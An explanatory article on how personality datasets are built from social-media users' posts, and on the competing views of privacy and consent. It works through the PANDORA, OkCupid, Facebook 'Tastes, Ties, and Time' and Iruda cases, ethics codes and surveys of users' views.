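# Privacy and consent in personality datasets built from social-media users

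## How a personality dataset is made

A personality dataset pairs what people wrote or did with a description of their personality, usually a set of trait scores or a type. Researchers and companies often build these datasets from social-media posts, because a single account can hold years of one person's writing. They use the datasets to train and test computer programs, including language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to continue or answer text. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) traces this work to 2005 and reviews 220 papers published since 2017. People may never learn that their posts are in a dataset, and what the builders owe them is disputed.

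### Two ways of describing a personality

Psychologists mostly describe personality with the Big Five, which scores a person on five scales: openness (curiosity and a taste for new experience), conscientiousness (order and reliability), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (consideration for others) and neuroticism (proneness to distress). The scales are based on the "lexical hypothesis" that speakers coin words for the differences between people that matter to them. Researchers therefore gathered English words for character, asked volunteers how well each word described them, and looked for words whose ratings rose and fell together. Several independent groups found the same five clusters, as Fang, Giachanou and colleagues recount in *On Text-based Personality Computing* (2022).

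The BFI-2, a questionnaire used in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), has 60 statements, twelve for each Big Five trait. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and each trait score is the average of the twelve answers after reversing those to oppositely worded statements. People who repeat a Big Five questionnaire some weeks later get similar scores. According to figures collected by Novikov and colleagues, the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.67 to 0.85, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Scores from different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9.

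The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types instead. It is based on Carl Jung's theory and classifies people on four either-or dimensions: extraversion or introversion (E/I), sensing or intuition (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P). Someone classified as introverted, intuitive, thinking and judging is an INTJ. Most personality psychologists reject the scheme, partly because most people are near the middle of any such dimension, so splitting it there puts nearly identical people in opposite categories. The MBTI is still popular with the public, and some online forums are devoted to it.

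An MBTI type posted beside a username still reveals a fair amount about four of the Big Five traits. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, compared the two systems on Reddit users who had reported results from both. MBTI introversion correlated with low Big Five extraversion at 0.75, and the other three letters correlated with openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness at 0.43 to 0.58. Neuroticism, the fifth trait, has no direct MBTI counterpart.

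### Where the labels come from

A questionnaire is the most direct source of a trait label. The dataset builder recruits people to fill one in and asks for their posts. The myPersonality project, a Facebook app whose users took personality tests and could donate their profile data, did this on the largest scale. People who give their data this way at least know that somebody is studying their personality. Their scores still contain error because some questions are misread or badly worded, and none of the 60 papers that Fang and colleagues reviewed dealt with this error.

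Many people post their own personality test results online, where dataset builders can collect them. Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums, lets users put a short tag called a flair beside their name, and in forums about MBTI the tag is often a personality type. Gjurković wrote search patterns to find these tags, discarded unclear ones such as "ENXJ" along with users whose tags conflicted, and searched comments for phrases like "I am an ESFJ" to find more users with rare types. Big Five scores took more work because people paste them into comments in many different formats. Automatic patterns extracted about four fifths of the first batch correctly, and the rest had to be copied by hand. PANDORA, the Reddit dataset presented in *PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020), has Big Five scores for 1,608 users.

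People who announce their type are not typical of the general population. Four introverted, intuitive types (INTP, INTJ, INFP and INFJ) made up three quarters of the MBTI-labelled users in Gjurković's dataset, but they account for roughly a ninth of the US population.

When users have neither taken a personality test nor stated a result, a language model can guess their traits. For *Orca*, Huang (2024) collected 200 posts from each of 500 X users and instructed a language model to play an expert in personality assessment. The model scored the posts in batches of ten on the Big Five traits and thirty narrower ones, giving one point for each trait that showed, and Huang averaged the scores across batches. For *PsyMemBehav*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model produce 41 descriptors, covering moral values and media literacy as well as the Big Five, for each of 5,862 real users of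 Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter. The researchers state that these descriptors are not validated measurements.

Personality guesses made from social-media data are weak for any one person. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), scores from OpenAI's GPT-4 had an average correlation of 0.31 with people's self-reports, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people. Novikov and colleagues counted only studies that kept training and test data apart, and put the credible upper limit of earlier methods at 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. Both figures are well below the correlation between two personality questionnaires.

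Di Cursi and colleagues tested a harder task, in which a model given a person's Facebook posts had to fill in the BFI-2 as that person would. The posts helped some models on some traits and otherwise made little difference. GPT-4's average error on openness looked respectable at 0.50 points on the five-point scale, but it was about 1.1 among the least open quarter of people and about 0.2 among the most open quarter, as one would expect from a model that rates nearly everybody as open. The test covered only 125 people, and its models are well behind the strongest of late 2026, so the results don't show the limit of what newer models can do.

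### From posts to a finished dataset

Dataset builders often collect much more of a user's writing than the tag or post that gives the personality label. Once Gjurković had a user's MBTI type, usually from a tag in a personality forum, he downloaded everything that user had posted on Reddit between January 2015 and November 2017. This produced 22.9 million comments by 13,631 people in 36,676 forums. Other builders start with the posts. For *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) chose the network Bluesky because its terms allow redistribution, filtered its public posts down to about 170 million from 650,000 users, and sampled about 3,000 people.

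The builder then groups the posts by author, since one post shows little about a personality. Di Cursi and colleagues merged posts that shared an author ID and dropped anyone with fewer than 25 posts, which left 125 of the 250 people in their source. Rahimzadeh and colleagues kept accounts with 100 to 1,000 posts over two years, because with fewer posts the model added made-up details to the life story it generated, and with more the text exceeded the model's input limit.

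Posts can be grouped by author even when a dataset has no author IDs. Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, used a public copy of PANDORA without them. No two people in it have the same combination of five trait scores, so Cho and Cheong used the scores alone to identify which posts came from the same person.

Cleaning removes duplicates, posts in other languages and accounts that post too rarely or too often. Some builders also try to hide users' identities at this stage. Rahimzadeh and colleagues deleted usernames, mentions, links, email addresses and phone numbers, ran a program to find real names and street addresses, replaced account IDs with random codes and made posting times less precise. They kept the record of who follows whom because they wanted to study the network.

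The labels then need a common scale. Gjurković turned verbal results such as "high" or "average" into numbers between 0 and 100 and converted some tests' raw scores into percentiles. After this step, a questionnaire score and a model's prediction can look the same in the dataset.

The last step depends on the purpose. To predict labels from posts, the builder trains a program on the posts and labels of most people in the dataset, then tests it on the rest. To get a written profile of someone, the builder gives that person's posts to a language model with a prompt. The prompt in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) covers what the person believes, whom they oppose and how they argue, and ends with a request for a profile "useful for roleplay simulation". Some builders then add details that no post contains.

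### What the datasets are for

Trait prediction is the oldest use of personality datasets. A program trained on one can score people who never took a personality test. Fang and colleagues list career choice, psychiatric treatment and early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease among the areas where knowing someone's personality could help. Gjurković adds marketing and tailoring online services.

Builders also want chatbots with a personality. Huang trained models to write in character, using the X users' posts together with their inferred scores and simulated profiles. Cho and Cheong condense a person's posts into a list of 128 numbers that steers a language model towards answering as that person would. They then rated the model's answers with a scorer trained on real human writing. Given the answers for one person from each side of an MBTI pair, the scorer ranked the two correctly about 78% of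 the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Reddit users with Big Five scores, the correlation between predicted and real traits was only about 0.2 at best. The MBTI group came from a forum about personality types, where members may well discuss their own type, and that could have inflated the higher figure.

A third use is simulating survey respondents. Rahimzadeh and colleagues had a language model answer questions from a US opinion survey as each profile, then measured how much the distribution of answers differed from the real one, with 0 meaning no difference. Their profiles scored 0.35 and 0.38 on two rounds of the survey, which was as good as or better than the rival method but far from the human baseline of 0.06 and 0.08. They caution that the profiles represent populations and subgroups and do not reconstruct any individual. Di Cursi and colleagues tested digital twins, which do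 aim to reconstruct an individual by setting up a language model to answer as one particular real person.

### One user, step by step

Joan is a made-up Reddit user whose flair in a forum about MBTI reads "INTJ, 31". Under the same pseudonym, she has written 600 comments elsewhere on the site over three years. She has written about her beehives, night shifts and difficult patients, and, in a few comments late one winter, about her brother's drinking.

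A dataset builder searches a forum for MBTI tags and finds a user who lists her personality type in her flair, the label beside her username. A program downloads all 600 of her comments and uses her account ID to combine them into one document. Cleaning replaces the ID with a code and deletes links and her brother's name, but leaves what she wrote about shifts, bees and drinking. A language model then reads the document and assigns trait scores. Finally, the builder asks the model to write a life story for a chatbot to use, and the model invents any details missing from the comments.

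| What the record holds | Status | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| INTJ, aged 31 | Disclosed | Joan's flair in the MBTI forum |
| Keeps bees | Disclosed | Her comments in a beekeeping forum |
| Works as a nurse | Inferred | Remarks about shifts and patients; she never names her job |
| Conscientiousness 82, neuroticism 70 (out of 100) | Inferred | A model's reading of all 600 comments |
| Is called Claire, grew up on a farm, is divorced | Invented | The model that wrote the life story |

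A disclosed attribute is one the person stated, an inferred attribute is one someone worked out about them, and an invented attribute is made up. The finished story presents all three with the same confidence, so a reader cannot tell which is which. These categories also don't determine whether an attribute is true, since an inferred or invented one may happen to be correct.

### Who is affected

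Joan wrote her flair for people who talk about personality types, and her comments about the drinking for anyone who might give advice. The dataset puts them together and adds a neuroticism score that she never published. Her brother posted nothing. The facts about him in the record come from Joan, and they remain there even if his name is removed.

The dataset also affects people who are not in it. Once a program has learned from Joan and thousands of others, its owner can run it on any stranger's posts, and Cho and Cheong's method can be closely fitted to a new person with about 30 seconds of computing. Flaws in the data carry over to the program. Gjurković warns that if the very open people in a dataset were all men, a model might learn to treat talk of cars and sport as a sign of openness. The consequences can be practical. Novikov and colleagues describe a dataset of YouTube clips whose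 extended version records both personality ratings and whether the speaker should get a job interview.

There are four competing views of what dataset builders owe social-media users. One is that researchers may collect and label public posts without asking. Another is that nobody should turn a person's posts into a description of their character without their agreement. A third is that builders may use the posts if they remove anything that could be used to trace the author. The fourth is that datasets should describe people invented by programs instead of real people.

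## The case for using public posts without asking

Many researchers who build personality datasets from social media never contact the people who wrote the posts. They hold that people who post publicly have already agreed to be read, so readers need no further permission. Joan, the made-up Reddit user, typed "INTJ, 31" into an optional label that every visitor to the forum can see. A researcher who later reads her comments does not deceive her, take up her time or access anything she had made private. Strangers read the same comments every day, and some no doubt form an opinion of her character.

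### Reasons for not asking

Supporters also think that asking for consent would often fail and would damage the research. Reddit accounts don't have public email addresses, and many go inactive long before a researcher finds them. SYNTHIA uses Bluesky posts from 650,000 people, too many for researchers to explain a study to each of them and answer their questions.

The people who agreed would also differ from those who refused or never replied. Surveys in general have this problem, but it may be worse in personality research because the decision to take part probably depends on personality. Willingness to help a stranger is close to what psychologists mean by agreeableness, and worry may keep others from signing up. A dataset of volunteers could then include too few disagreeable and anxious people, and the researcher would have no data on the missing people to correct for this.

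Supporters weigh these costs of asking against the harm of going ahead, which they consider small. Researchers mostly publish averages and correlations, and a finding that open people write more about music reveals nothing about any particular user. The research can also expose faults in other programs. Gjurković and colleagues used PANDORA, their Reddit dataset, to check a program that guesses a writer's gender. The program misclassified 14.4% of the women and 8.1% of the men, and it did worse on women who had reported "thinking" or "perceiving" MBTI types. Finding the link with personality required a dataset that joins posts, gender and type.

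### The rules behind the view

In the United States, the main rule on research with people is the Common Rule, a policy shared by many federal agencies. It requires informed consent and approval by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks studies for ethical problems. It applies to research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, so it generally does not cover research a company funds itself.

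Joan has these protections only if she counts as a "human subject". Under the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a living person is one if a researcher obtains information by intervening in their life or interacting with them, or if a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information" about them. Downloading old comments involves no interaction, so Joan's status depends on whether her comments count as identifiable private information.

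Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where the person can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record it, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows who the person is or could readily find out. Joan posted her comments where anyone could read them, so on an ordinary reading they are not private and she is not a human subject. The researcher then needs neither her consent nor a review.

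Even if a review board judged some of a user's comments to be private, the researcher could still rely on an exemption for research that reuses existing information. One ground for the exemption is that the information is publicly available. Another is that the researcher records it in a way that hides people's identities, does not contact them and does not try to re-identify them. A researcher relying on the second ground would lose it by writing to people to ask their permission.

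HHS also leaves biography, journalism and history outside the rule when they focus directly on specific people. A biographer may study one named person in depth without a review board's approval, so a supporter can fairly ask why someone who reads 10,000 pseudonymous accounts and names nobody should face stricter demands. One answer is that a living subject of a biography can usually find the book and dispute it, while few people in a personality dataset know that it exists.

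The Common Rule supports this case less than it first appears to. It does not define "publicly available". Its definition of a human subject covers people about whom a researcher generates private information, and a neuroticism score computed from public comments might count as such information. The rule also directs review boards to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so even a full review of a personality dataset would not consider what employers or advertisers might later do with a program trained on it.

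The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the US, has a separate ethics code with its own waiver. It lets psychologists do archival research, meaning research on existing records, without informed consent under certain conditions. There must be no reasonable expectation that the research will cause distress or harm. Disclosing what people said must not expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, employability or reputation, and the researcher must protect confidentiality. None of these conditions concerns whether the records are public, so research on a closed archive could qualify and research on public posts could fail. The code also lets psychologists skip consent wherever law or institutional regulations permit it, and a researcher exempt under the Common Rule could try to use that provision.

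The APA may narrow the waiver. A draft code from December 2024 would have psychologists refrain from using archival data from open sources such as social media if the people who posted it had not consented and would not reasonably have understood that it could end up in research that a reasonable person would call sensitive. Under that wording, a psychologist could no longer rely on Joan's comments being public and would have to consider what she understood when she wrote them. The APA received thousands of comments before the consultation closed in March 2025, according to *Ethics*, a page kept by the International Association of Applied Psychology. The revision was still a draft when the APA drew up *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme of ethics sessions for its August 2026 convention.

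### MBTI9k and PANDORA

Gjurković and Šnajder (2018) introduced the first large personality dataset from Reddit and made two versions publicly available. The full version pairs every comment with its author's MBTI type. The smaller one, MBTI9k, covers the 9,111 users who had written more than 1,000 words. For MBTI9k, they deleted all comments from 122 forums about MBTI and replaced every mention of a type with a placeholder. They did this so that a program would have to learn from people's writing rather than from explicit mentions of their type, not to protect privacy.

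Their paper has no ethics statement. It mentions privacy as a reason why personality data are scarce, and anonymity as an advantage of Reddit, because people who post under their real names are more reluctant to show their true personality. This complicates the argument that Joan chose to publish, because she did so under a name that she thought nobody could connect with her, and the dataset is more useful because she felt free to be frank. Her pseudonym also protects her in the dataset, as long as nobody traces it.

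Gjurković and Šnajder found that, besides their own personality type, users' flairs gave their age, gender and marital status, their partner's personality type, and medical diagnoses such as "Aspie" for Asperger's syndrome. They also computed when each user posted and how many posts the user had made in forums marked for over-18s. Anyone could have worked these things out from the site, but hardly anybody would have bothered to do it for one stranger, and the dataset contains this information for thousands of users.

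Gjurković and colleagues started from this collection when they built PANDORA, which holds 17.6 million comments by 10,288 users. Besides the personality labels, they added age for 2,324 users, gender for 3,084 and country for 2,146. They found these details by reading every flair a user had ever shown and searching comments for statements such as "I'm 18 years old". A user who gave an age in one forum and a city in another now has both in one record.

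PANDORA's ethics statement cites the APA's waiver for archival research and Reddit's user agreement, in which users accept that their comments are public and that Reddit passes them to other services. The researchers removed content at users' request and promised to do the same for later requests and pass them on to Reddit. An academic IRB approved the study.

The IRB's approval is the strongest of these grounds because it came from people outside the project. The summary of the APA waiver omits the condition that the research should not be reasonably expected to cause distress or harm, which is the hardest condition to meet for comments about illness or family trouble. The user agreement confirms that the comments are public, but accepting it falls far short of informed consent to a study of one's personality. Removal on request helps only people who know about the dataset, and it does not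 delete copies that others already hold, such as the public one that Cho and Cheong used.

PANDORA also weakens the practical arguments for not asking. A small team could send a private message to the 1,608 people with Big Five scores, and even to all 10,288 users. Gjurković and Šnajder describe a study of 15.4 million Facebook posts by 75,000 volunteers from the myPersonality project, far more people than their own dataset covers. Skipping consent did not give them a balanced sample either, since people who announce an MBTI type are atypical. Asking would have added another filter, perhaps a bad one, but the sample was already skewed.

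Researchers have also cited public availability to defend using data from sites other than Reddit. Bassignana, Nissim and Patti (2020) built *Personal-ITY* from comments that 1,048 people had left on Italian YouTube videos. They found people who had mentioned an MBTI type under ten videos about the theory, then collected their comments on other videos from the same channels. They note in their ethics statement that all of the material was publicly available at the time. They withheld users' channel IDs but released their usernames, on the grounds that usernames are not unique, and they did not intend the dataset for commercial use.

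Bassignana and colleagues checked 300 comments by hand and found that 19 gave a wrong or doubtful label. One was a joke that every INTJ in the world seemed to be commenting on the video. A person labelled because of such a joke posted the comment publicly but never published the personality type now listed beside their username.

### Reporting by group

A later study of PANDORA comes closer to what supporters of this view have in mind. In *You Are What You Talk About*, Jukić, Vukojević and Šnajder (2023) studied how people's expressed opinions relate to their personality. They extracted sentences that express an opinion from the comments, used a program to sort them into 20 topics such as music, religion and politics, and measured how much each user wrote on each topic. They then compared these shares with detailed personality scores reported by 127 users. Most of the correlations were small,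 and a few were above 0.4.

The PANDORA paper cites the same APA waiver and also reports an IRB's approval. Because Reddit users can delete their data, the researchers removed deleted accounts and comments from the dataset, so Joan could withdraw by deleting her account, without ever hearing of PANDORA. They also presented results only for groups, to protect users' identities.

Reporting results by group is a much better fit with the claim that research on public posts harms nobody, though Jukić and colleagues do not go that far themselves. They warn that careless generalisation from their results could lead to discrimination against certain groups, and that someone could use the method to make decisions about individuals, for instance in targeted advertising. They strongly advise against this use but cannot prevent it. Their paper also quotes some comments, without usernames, on subjects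 including abortion and transgender people. Searching for a sentence quoted word for word may lead back to its author, so reporting by group protects people only if the examples do not identify individuals either.

### The OkCupid release

The hardest case for this view is a dataset that Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, two researchers in Denmark, put online in May 2016. It covered nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. A program had copied their usernames, ages, locations, sexual preferences and personality traits, along with their answers to the questions OkCupid uses to match people, on subjects such as sex, drugs and religion. When asked whether he had tried to make the data anonymous, Kirkegaard said he had not, because they were already public. The accompanying paper likewise argued that the release "merely presents it in a more useful form". The Open Science Framework,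 which hosted the dataset, took it down after OkCupid made a copyright complaint.

The defence is essentially the same as for MBTI9k, that the researchers collected only what users had chosen to publish. Critics objected that some profiles had never been public, because OkCupid let users show their profiles only to people who had logged in. Michael Zimmer, a scholar of internet research ethics, pointed out in *Wired* that the program had at first used an OkCupid account, so it had probably copied profiles that outsiders could not see.

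A supporter of using public posts can accept this objection without changing position, since a profile behind a login was not public. The Common Rule did not govern the Danish project, but its definition of private information supports this view. Users answered the questions to find a partner, and those who hid their profiles from outsiders could reasonably expect that nobody would publish the answers. The objection is weaker than it looks, though, because anyone could open a free account within minutes. It also doesn't apply to users whose profiles were open to everyone, so a supporter who thinks that being public settles the matter has to accept the release of their data.

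The other objections concern what the release contained. It included usernames, so anyone who knew a colleague's username could look up that colleague's answers about sex, and many people use one username on several sites. Learning the same things about thousands of users on OkCupid itself would have taken days of clicking. But the usernames and intimate answers on open profiles were already public, so anyone who objects to publishing them needs to explain why spreading public information can be wrong.

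The APA's waiver provides such a reason, because it depends on harm and confidentiality. Answers about drug use could damage a person's reputation or job prospects, and a file with usernames does not protect confidentiality, so the OkCupid release fails both conditions. (Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's view that information should flow by the norms of the setting in which people shared it, provides a different reason, which bears on the case for asking first.) A supporter who accepts the APA's conditions can still hold that researchers may read and analyse public posts without asking, but has to give up the stronger claim, on which Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær relied, that anyone may copy, combine and republish whatever is public.

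The same conditions then apply to datasets that caused no scandal. Personal-ITY also kept usernames, though a personality type is much less damaging than an answer about drugs. The PANDORA paper at least argues that the work met the conditions. Nobody made that argument for MBTI9k when it came out, and its counts of posts in adult forums could embarrass any user whose account someone traced.

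## The case for asking people first

People who want dataset builders to ask first can accept that Joan's comments were public but deny that posting something for one audience means agreeing to any later use of it. Joan wrote about her brother's drinking in the hope that strangers would reply with advice. She had no reason to expect a researcher to combine that comment with 599 others and compute a neuroticism score, so on this view the researcher needs her agreement.

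### Privacy as a matter of setting

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, developed the theory behind this view, contextual integrity. She holds that every social setting has norms about where information should go. A doctor may describe a patient's rash to a specialist, for example, but would break those norms by describing it to the patient's employer. In her theory, whether information is secret matters less than whether it is shared in the way people in that setting expect.

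To apply the theory, one starts with the setting and its purposes, then describes who sends information there, whom it concerns, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence or in exchange for help. One then describes the new practice in the same way and compares the two. A difference counts against the new practice, but its defenders can justify it by showing that it serves the setting's purposes, or wider moral values, better than the old one.

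Here is the comparison for Joan's comment about her brother:

| | In the forum | In the trait dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | People giving each other advice | Research or product development |
| Sender | Joan | The dataset builder |
| Subject | Joan and her brother | Joan and her brother |
| Recipient | Forum readers | Anyone who obtains the dataset |
| Kind of information | An account of a bad winter | The same account, 599 other comments and a set of trait scores |
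| Terms | Readers may reply, and Joan may edit or delete | Joan hears nothing and cannot recall copies |

Only the people the data describes stay the same. A builder might answer that a study of such forums could help families like Joan's. That is a reasonable defence of the study, but a poor defence of a chatbot that uses her life story. The theory also explains why the OkCupid release troubled people whose profiles were open to everyone, since users had answered the site's questions to find a partner.

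The argument from contextual integrity is weakened by the difficulty of establishing norms. Search engines index Reddit and journalists quote it, so someone could argue that copying is already a norm of the public web. Contextual integrity also doesn't always require consent. A flow of information that fits the norms needs none, and a flow that exposes Joan's brother may be wrong even if Joan agrees to it. To derive a duty to ask from the theory, a supporter needs evidence of what users expect and a reason why the decision should be Joan's.

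### A say in one's own description

One reason to ask people first is that they have an interest in how others describe them. Joan chose to describe herself as "INTJ, 31", but someone else gave her the score "neuroticism 70", which she has never seen and might dispute. Michael Zimmer, who later criticised the OkCupid release, argues in *But the data is already public* (2010) that taking people's information out of its intended setting and amassing it in a database is an affront to their dignity, even if nobody ever uses it to do tangible harm.

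A personality score in a dataset differs from the descriptions that friends, colleagues and critics give of us without our consent. We can argue with a friend who calls us anxious, but a score reaches strangers who will never hear our side, and scores that models infer from posts are often wrong about individuals. These problems support a right to see and correct the score at least as strongly as a right to refuse it in advance. People can't correct a record they don't know about, though, and asking them beforehand is the surest way to tell them it exists.

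### Tastes, Ties, and Time

Zimmer made his argument about a Facebook dataset called "Tastes, Ties, and Time", which researchers from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, released in September 2008. It covered all 1,640 first-year students at an unnamed American college, 97.4% of whom had Facebook profiles. It contained no personality scores, but it recorded students' gender, ethnicity, home state, political views and friendships. The team was holding back the labels for their favourite music, books and films until 2011. It planned to collect the profiles every year for four years and linked them to the college's housing records. Facebook, the college and a university ethics committee had agreed to this, but nobody asked the students.

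The team's research assistants came from the same college as the students whose profiles they downloaded. At the time, Facebook users could limit a profile to people in their own college network, so an assistant may have seen and saved pages that outsiders could not open. The researchers acknowledged in the dataset's documentation that a profile was "public" or "private" only from the point of view of the assistant who downloaded it. They collected only what each assistant could see by default and left out 152 profiles that the assistants could find but not view. Zimmer objects that a student who shared a page with fellow students had not shared it with everyone who might apply for the data. The college also gave the researchers housing details and email addresses that it held for administrative purposes.

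Jason Kaufman, who led the Facebook project, compared it to sitting in a public square and taking notes on passers-by, which nobody would expect to require consent. Zimmer replied that an observer in a square sees whoever happens to walk past and can only guess at their age or background. The Facebook team worked from a list of names and saved the profiles of nearly everyone on it, including political views and sexual interests that such an observer could not have noted down. The same objection applies to a program that downloads everything a Reddit user has written.

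The researchers had removed names before the release, but within days Zimmer worked out that the college was Harvard. He used the public documentation and the researchers' remarks, without opening the data. Only Harvard offered that set of degree subjects. He did not try to identify any student, though some would have been easy to find, such as the only one from Montana. Within two weeks of the release the team stopped approving requests for the data, which were still offline in May 2010.

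Students who had consented would have had just as much reason to worry about that discovery, so it is weak evidence for a duty to ask. The argument for consent depends on what the students expected when they filled in their profiles. Zimmer inferred those expectations from Facebook's purpose and privacy settings, and reported no interviews with students.

### What users say about being studied

In July 2016, 268 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, answered an online questionnaire about research on tweets. Nearly all lived in the United States, and they mainly used public Twitter accounts. About 61% had not known that researchers use tweets, and 65% thought that researchers should not do so without permission. Even so, 53% said they would let a university researcher use one of their tweets, while 14% said they would not and 33% said it would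 depend.

How comfortable they felt varied widely with the circumstances:

| If researchers used a tweet of theirs and... | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| a program analysed it and no person read it | 17% |
| they analysed it with millions of others | 21% |
| they also analysed profile details such as location | 55% |
| they never told the person | 67% |

Nearly half of the Twitter users in a paid survey were uncomfortable with a study that used their entire Twitter history, compared with 27% for a single tweet. A personality dataset such as PANDORA has features that reassured respondents: programs do most of the reading, and the collection is large. It also has the features that bothered them most: whole histories, details such as age and country, and no notice to the people included. The questionnaire did not mention personality scores. People who take paid surveys probably mind being studied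 less than others do, so opposition among Twitter users as a whole may have been stronger.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey on the broader question of whether companies should be free to train AI on public data without explicit consent. Of 212 members of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Among 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 64% were against and 31% in favour. The question mentions social-media posts, although Loakman and Lin mostly discuss copyrighted work. The percentages are a rough guide, because they recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people swap survey answers, and most respondents lived in Europe. The question was also about companies, and people may be more lenient towards a university.

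Most of the Twitter users did not know that the research took place, which undercuts the claim that people who post publicly have in effect agreed to research. Majority opinion does not create a duty by itself, however.

### What makes consent valid

A person gives informed consent when they understand what data will be collected and why, agree to that specific use, can refuse without losing something they need, and can withdraw later. Someone building a personality dataset would have to tell people that it will include scores for their personality traits, since few would guess this from a request for their posts.

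Accepting a website's terms of service meets few of these conditions. *Data journalism and the ethics of publishing Twitter data* describes a 2017 Social Data Science Lab survey of social-media users, in which 94% knew that platforms had such terms and 65% had read them at least in part. But even someone who read Reddit's agreement carefully would not expect a model to rate their conscientiousness.

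A South Korean case tested how much data use broad privacy terms can permit. In December 2020 the company Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The company had trained it on private conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, that people had uploaded to two earlier Scatter Lab apps. One of them, Science of Love, analysed couples' messages for signs of affection. The apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" among the uses of the data, and the company treated logging in as agreement.

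In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000. It found that the company had used some 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. Iruda, the company's chatbot, drew its replies from a store of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. The commission ruled that users had not consented to the chatbot by logging in under a policy that mentioned "new service development", and that no one would have expected a chatbot from that phrase.

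The ruling concerned private chats, so it does not decide what a builder owes Joan for public comments. But its reasoning applies to any builder who treats terms of service as consent. If people who gave Scatter Lab their chats had not agreed to their use for a chatbot, a general clause in Reddit's terms can hardly count as Joan's agreement to a personality profile.

Researchers can also ask for consent badly. In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), participants read a scenario about sharing their X data with universities. Under the consent form, they had to read and accept its terms within one minute or leave the study. A minute may be enough for a short questionnaire, but it is too short to weigh up handing over ten years of posts.

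### People who never had the choice

An account holder's consent does not cover the other people whose information is in the account. Each chat that a Science of Love user uploaded also contained the other person's messages, and that person may never have heard of the app. Public posts have the same problem in a milder form. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) presents a dataset of social-media posts from people who knew and agreed to how the researchers would use their posts. The researchers still warn that the posts may contain information about people who did not take part. They blurred faces and removed names in the public version and share the original only on request.

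Even one volunteer's data can involve thousands of other people. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a program that imitates the lead author, using messages he had exchanged between 2013 and 2024. The archive held 434,085 messages, 38.9% of them his, and involved 2,949 other people who had not explicitly consented. An ethics board reviewed the project. Only the lead author saw the raw messages, and the team removed identifying details and destroyed the processed archive at the end. They acknowledge that nobody can now get permission from everyone in a decade-old archive.

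In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarise and answer conversations in Apple's Messages app on a Mac. Sataua (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the person who installs the plugin must approve the access, but the other people in the conversations need not. OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, does not index the whole history, and keeps the content on the user's computer unless the user chooses to store the conversation in the cloud.

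These limits govern when ChatGPT reads messages and where it keeps them, but not what the user may ask about the other people. Joan's brother could install the plugin and ask what ten years of texts reveal about her character, and she would get no notice. The result would be a private description of one person, not a dataset, but it would use her words without her agreement.

Critics disagree about how new this is. Paul Walsh, a security expert, told Sataua that the plugin amounts to letting a third party into a conversation. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought the comparison with spyware "a little too strong" because the feature is off until the user turns it on, though he still saw a significant risk. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* treats the plugin mainly as a problem of trust between people, since any contact could always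 take screenshots, and adds that AI increases the risk. A screenshot breaks the same trust, but it captures one exchange that somebody picked out, while the plugin makes years of exchanges searchable.

Proton, which sells a rival assistant, suggests that users consider asking their contacts first. Wellyanto and colleagues would rather put the controls in the messaging service, which can notify the other person, block access to a particular conversation if they refuse, and cut off access later. These controls would not affect the August plugin, because it reads a copy of the messages on the user's own computer.

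*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes a different remedy, assemblies in which users and non-users jointly decide whether a company may reuse data. In one scenario, a company wants to train AI on photos users had already uploaded, and the assembly refuses because the users could not have foreseen this use when they agreed. An assembly could represent people like Joan's brother, who has no account and whom no builder would think to ask. But it could also outvote him, so he would have a say in the decision without the power to refuse.

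### What asking achieves and what it costs

Several projects have built detailed records of people by asking them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a recruitment firm to find 1,052 Americans who together resembled the US population in traits such as age, region, education, income and political views. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model to create a digital twin of that participant. The twins matched participants' answers to a long-running US social survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

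Asking also let the team set terms for later use. They give other researchers open access to combined answers on fixed tasks and restrict access to the answers of individual twins. Withdrawal is technically simple because the transcript is added to the model's instructions each time, so deleting it ends the twin. Removing one person's contribution from a model trained on the interviews would be much harder.

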